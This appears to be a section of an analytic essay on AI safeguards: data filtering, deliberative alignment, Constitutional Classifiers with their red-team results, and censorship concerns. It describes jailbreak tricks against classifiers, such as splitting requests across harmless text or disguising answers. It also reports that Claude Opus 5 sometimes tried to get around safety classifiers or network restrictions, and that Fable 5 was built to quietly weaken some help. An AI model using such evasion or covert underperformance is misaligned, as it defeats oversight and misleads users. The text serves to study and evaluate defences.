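Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text. It promises filters for specific harms in future models, which implies that Beam had none for topics such as weapons-related biology.

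Beam's test scores are consistent with that. It scored 61 per cent on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models, although four others were within a point. The median expert scored below 31 per cent on questions from their own field. Reflection still rates Beam's biological risk as limited, because its framework covers only the risk a release adds to that from comparable open models. Under this standard, each developer can cite the others' unfiltered models as a reason not to filter its own.

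All 13 models scored at least 48 per cent, including gpt-oss-120b, whose pretraining data OpenAI had filtered for hazardous biology. This doesn't show that the filter failed, because there was no unfiltered gpt-oss to compare it with.

OpenAI discloses less about its newer models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU's AI Act, gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". The most specific entry covers content illegal in the EU, which OpenAI may remove with keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files. No entry covers lawful but dangerous knowledge, such as a virology paper might contain. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the optional field for other information about data processing.

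Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long, but its account of the training data describes filtering only as "deduplication and classification", so it is unclear whether Anthropic used anything like the weapons filter that Chen and colleagues had tested at the company a year earlier.

Older open models follow a similar pattern. Ball and Hackemann, citing the paper on Meta's Llama 3, say the established steps are removing duplicates, personal information, and websites with unsafe, adult or low-quality content. Google's model cards for Gemma list filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive data. Such filters protect privacy and keep out illegal material, but they aren't designed to keep a model from learning a scientific subject.

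Developers of biology models have been more specific. ESM3-open's developers removed viral sequences from the protein model's training data, and Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, out of the genome model's data. Because these exclusions are clearly defined, outsiders can test them by measuring how well the model predicts the missing sequences. They can also try to restore the missing ability, which took few resources in the protein-model study by Maiwald and colleagues.

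### Written policies in post-training

Reflection describes its safety training in much more detail than its filters. It trained a separate version of Beam for safety, using a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. A model receives the written safety policy along with a request and writes several answers, each with its reasoning. A judge model discards answers that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Another model then rewrites the reasoning so it no longer recites the policy, and Beam trains on the result without seeing the policy.

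The reinforcement learning that followed raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3 per cent in relative terms, but lowered compliance with harmless requests by 10.5 per cent. Reflection then trained the final model to imitate both the safety version and a version trained for ability. This lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4 per cent and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9 per cent. On Reflection's own test, the released Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and answers 81.5 per cent of harmless ones.

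Anthropic aimed Opus 5's post-training at the values in Claude's constitution, and reports that the model did better than its recent predecessors on an automated behavioral audit. The audit measures the finished model, so it can't show how much any one stage of training contributed. Separating the effects of the stages requires experiments such as those in *Teaching Claude Why*.

### How Constitutional Classifiers enforce written rules

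Anthropic also enforces rules while Claude is answering. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the system, the best-documented example of its kind. The system's "constitution" is a list of forbidden and permitted subjects, different from the constitution that describes Claude's values. For chemical weapons, the forbidden subjects include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include school chemistry and the properties of household products.

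The lists become training data in three steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests on each subject, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts and combine them with known jailbreak techniques. A model also invents new attacks.
3. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless conversations, which teaches the classifiers what not to block.

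They then train two classifiers on this data, one for the user's prompt and one for Claude's answer. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the program stops the answer.

The output classifier is therefore a value function like those in controlled decoding, but the program uses it to stop an answer rather than to choose the next token. As in *FUDGE*, each unfinished text gets the label of the whole text during training. Unlike in *FUDGE*, the loss depends more and more on the highest estimate so far as training proceeds, because a stopped answer can't resume. A single false alarm early in a harmless answer therefore counts as an error even if later estimates are low.

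As with InferenceGuard, the guarantee applies to a learned score, not actual harm, and it also depends on the software around the classifier. During testing, a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, which made it seem that one attacker had found a jailbreak that worked on every question.

### What attackers achieved against the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours (90 per cent confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

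None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model gives. When full detail was required, no report succeeded on more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. The best attacks mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by eliciting very long answers that happened to mention many of the expected points.

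Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success has limited use for someone who has to complete a long process. In a calculation they call illustrative, if each step had an independent 60 per cent chance of yielding a detailed answer, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process would be 0.6 per cent. The steps are unlikely to be independent, though, because an attacker who finds a technique that works once will try it again.

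The researchers also replayed a sample of the attack prompts with different layers of defence. Attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model without safety training, 14 per cent with ordinary safety training, 2 per cent with the input classifier added, and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers. Few public measurements separate the layers of a deployed kind of defence. Safety training may look weak here partly because the prompts came from people trying to defeat the whole system, and many of the prompts had already changed the meaning of the question.

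The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude traffic. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. In automated tests on chemical weapons, this version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 real conversations tested. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. False refusals were more common on chemistry questions.

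These two sets of results come from different versions of the system and different kinds of test. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused almost half of all traffic. The usable version was tested against a fixed collection of attacks, which included techniques missing from the classifiers' training data but couldn't adapt to the defence as a person would.

### A cheaper successor

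*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks on the older design and introduces a replacement. Some attackers scattered a request over harmless-looking text. Others had Claude disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which couldn't see the prompt, would not recognise it. Such tricks also make the model less accurate. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent. The loss varied enough that attackers could probably find tricks that reduce accuracy less.

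The new "exchange classifier" evaluates the answer together with the prompt. Running it on everything increased compute by half, so the researchers added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe that uses activations Claude already computes. For Gemma 3, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

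Training the probe showed that predicting harm differs from detecting it. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful. A classifier trained to predict the final label gives the opening a 50 per cent chance of harm. That forecast is correct, but it is a poor reason to stop a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore changed the loss so that tokens count for little unless the probe is fairly confident of harm. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger a stop.

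They then tested four designs. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got more than five of eight weapons questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
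| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is that the newest design uses less computation than the older one. If the older design's overhead was close to the 23.7 per cent measured in 2025, the newest adds less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude.

The improvement in security is less certain. At the oldest design's rate, testers would expect to find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would still have about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The reward scheme, the questions and the guarded models also changed between tests. No one in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the newest design in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

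The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, about a third lower than its own figure of 0.073 per cent for the older design. It compares the new rate with the 0.38 per cent from 2025 instead, which suggests a reduction of almost nine-tenths. The newest design refuses slightly more than the two before it.

The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. The classifier ran in a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system scores requests without acting on them. The figure is good evidence that few users would notice the classifier, but it doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it can't show how many harmful requests the classifier missed. The only evidence of that comes from the attack programme, where the researchers knew what the attackers wanted.

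### Structured output in commercial interfaces

Outside safety, the most familiar form of constrained decoding is the structured output that companies sell to software developers. The developer supplies a JSON schema, and the provider masks every token that would break it. When OpenAI launched its version in August 2024, it reported that a new model scored 93 per cent on its test of complex schemas with training alone, and 100 per cent with constrained decoding added.

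OpenAI's promise that answers would match the schema came with exceptions. An answer can fail to match if it reaches the token limit or the model refuses the request, and the values inside a valid object can still be wrong. OpenAI also supported only part of the JSON Schema language. Anthropic's later version has the same exceptions for refusals and token limits.

Masking cannot stop a response from being cut off at the token limit or from containing wrong values. Providers also choose to let safety training override the format, because a strict mask could leave the model no way to refuse. Software that relies on the format therefore has to handle refusals.

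### One model with and without its safeguards

Anthropic now releases its most capable model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields must apply for access to Mythos. The pair is the closest thing in public use to a comparison of the same model with and without a safeguard.

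Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions likewise describes them as two configurations of one model. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own results put them 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The cyber safeguards caused the gap, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Measuring refusals on ordinary traffic can miss such a loss, because most users never ask for anything as close to the restricted subject as advanced programming.

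This comparison measures the drawbacks of the safeguards, but not how much harm they prevent. It also doesn't test data filtering or training on a constitution, because the two forms of the model have the same weights and therefore the same training history.

With Fable 5, a classifier passed some of the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. In Anthropic's attack tests on the 5.1 versions, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, according to paddo. The fallback's resistance to attack therefore matters as much as the classifier's accuracy, although a weaker model should be less useful to the attacker.

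Real adversaries can find weaknesses that testing missed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique for Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls. The model returned in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one known attack, which the developers could study before building the defence, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a new one.

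The incident also shows how quickly a company can change a safeguard that is separate from the model's weights. With Opus 5, Anthropic kept Fable 5's cyber safeguards but began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders often need. It still blocked such searches in compiled programs.

When several defences work together, it is hard to tell which of them prevented an attack. To guard against chemical and biological weapons misuse, Anthropic combines classifiers with restricted exemptions, rewards for reported jailbreaks, threat intelligence, rapid response plans, and protection against theft of the model weights. It considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but "still not negligible". OpenAI describes a similar set of defences for GPT-6 Astra, with training to refuse harmful cyber requests, further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop suspicious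 activity. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because these tests replay past events, they cannot show what an attacker or an agent would have tried after being blocked.

Agents can themselves work against the safeguards. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it found occasional attempts by the model to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, always to finish the user's task. These occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, though that rate covers only the attempts that were detected. A chat benchmark can't provide this kind of evidence, because no one designed these situations to provoke the behaviour.

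### The same tools in a censor's hands

A classifier that enforces a list of forbidden subjects works the same way whatever is on the list. Ball and Hackemann therefore argue that alignment research also improves the tools of censorship. To avoid calling every restriction censorship, they count a use as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision.

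Deployed systems provide examples of steering at each stage of a model's development and use. A 2024 *Financial Times* article reported that Chinese companies use keywords to filter content that conflicts with official values out of training data. The Chinese regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, as an output filter would.

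Censorship can also spread through training data without any decision by the developer. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave more censored answers in simplified Chinese, presumably because much of the available text in that script had passed through state censorship.

Ball and Hackemann consider two replies. The first is that governments that want to censor can simply ban a model, as China has done with Western ones. This reply is weak because users know when a service is banned but may not know that an answer is incomplete. The second is that laws and independent courts limit abuse in democracies. That depends on the country, and Ball and Hackemann point out that in the United States the Constitution might even protect a private company that slants its model's answers.

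Ball and Hackemann's examples of censorship are keyword lists, sets of prompts to refuse and hidden instructions. These techniques are old or simple, so a censor doesn't need the latest alignment research, and abandoning that research would mainly remove protection from everyone else. They don't want to stop it either, because unaligned models can help criminals and harm vulnerable users.

This reply becomes less convincing as the tools improve. A keyword list is easy to notice because it blocks many innocent questions, but a classifier that refuses one request in 2,000 and costs almost nothing to run is much harder to notice. Developers can adapt the classifiers built by Sharma and colleagues to a new threat by editing the written categories. Sharma and colleagues present this as an advantage, but a government could use the same method to target political dissent.

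Ball and Hackemann describe some opponents of alignment as valuing jailbreaks for the same reason that people in repressive countries value software for getting around internet blocks. A classifier robust enough to stop weapons jailbreaks would also stop people from using jailbreaks to escape censorship if its list of blocked topics were political. Users could still avoid the classifier by running a model with open weights themselves, but the effects of a pretraining filter would remain in the weights.

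Ball and Hackemann propose disclosing training methods and data, at least to independent auditors, as well as better tests for suppressed information and competition between models. A case from June 2026 suggests that disclosure can work. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 was at first designed to give weaker help with building highly capable AI, without telling users. The methods Anthropic listed included rewriting the prompt and adding steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activations in a chosen direction.

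Anthropic described this practice in the document it published with the model and changed the practice after the controversy that followed. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated two days after the release, an earlier version described the safeguards in their initial form. Users would have struggled to discover the practice themselves, since a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary mediocre one.
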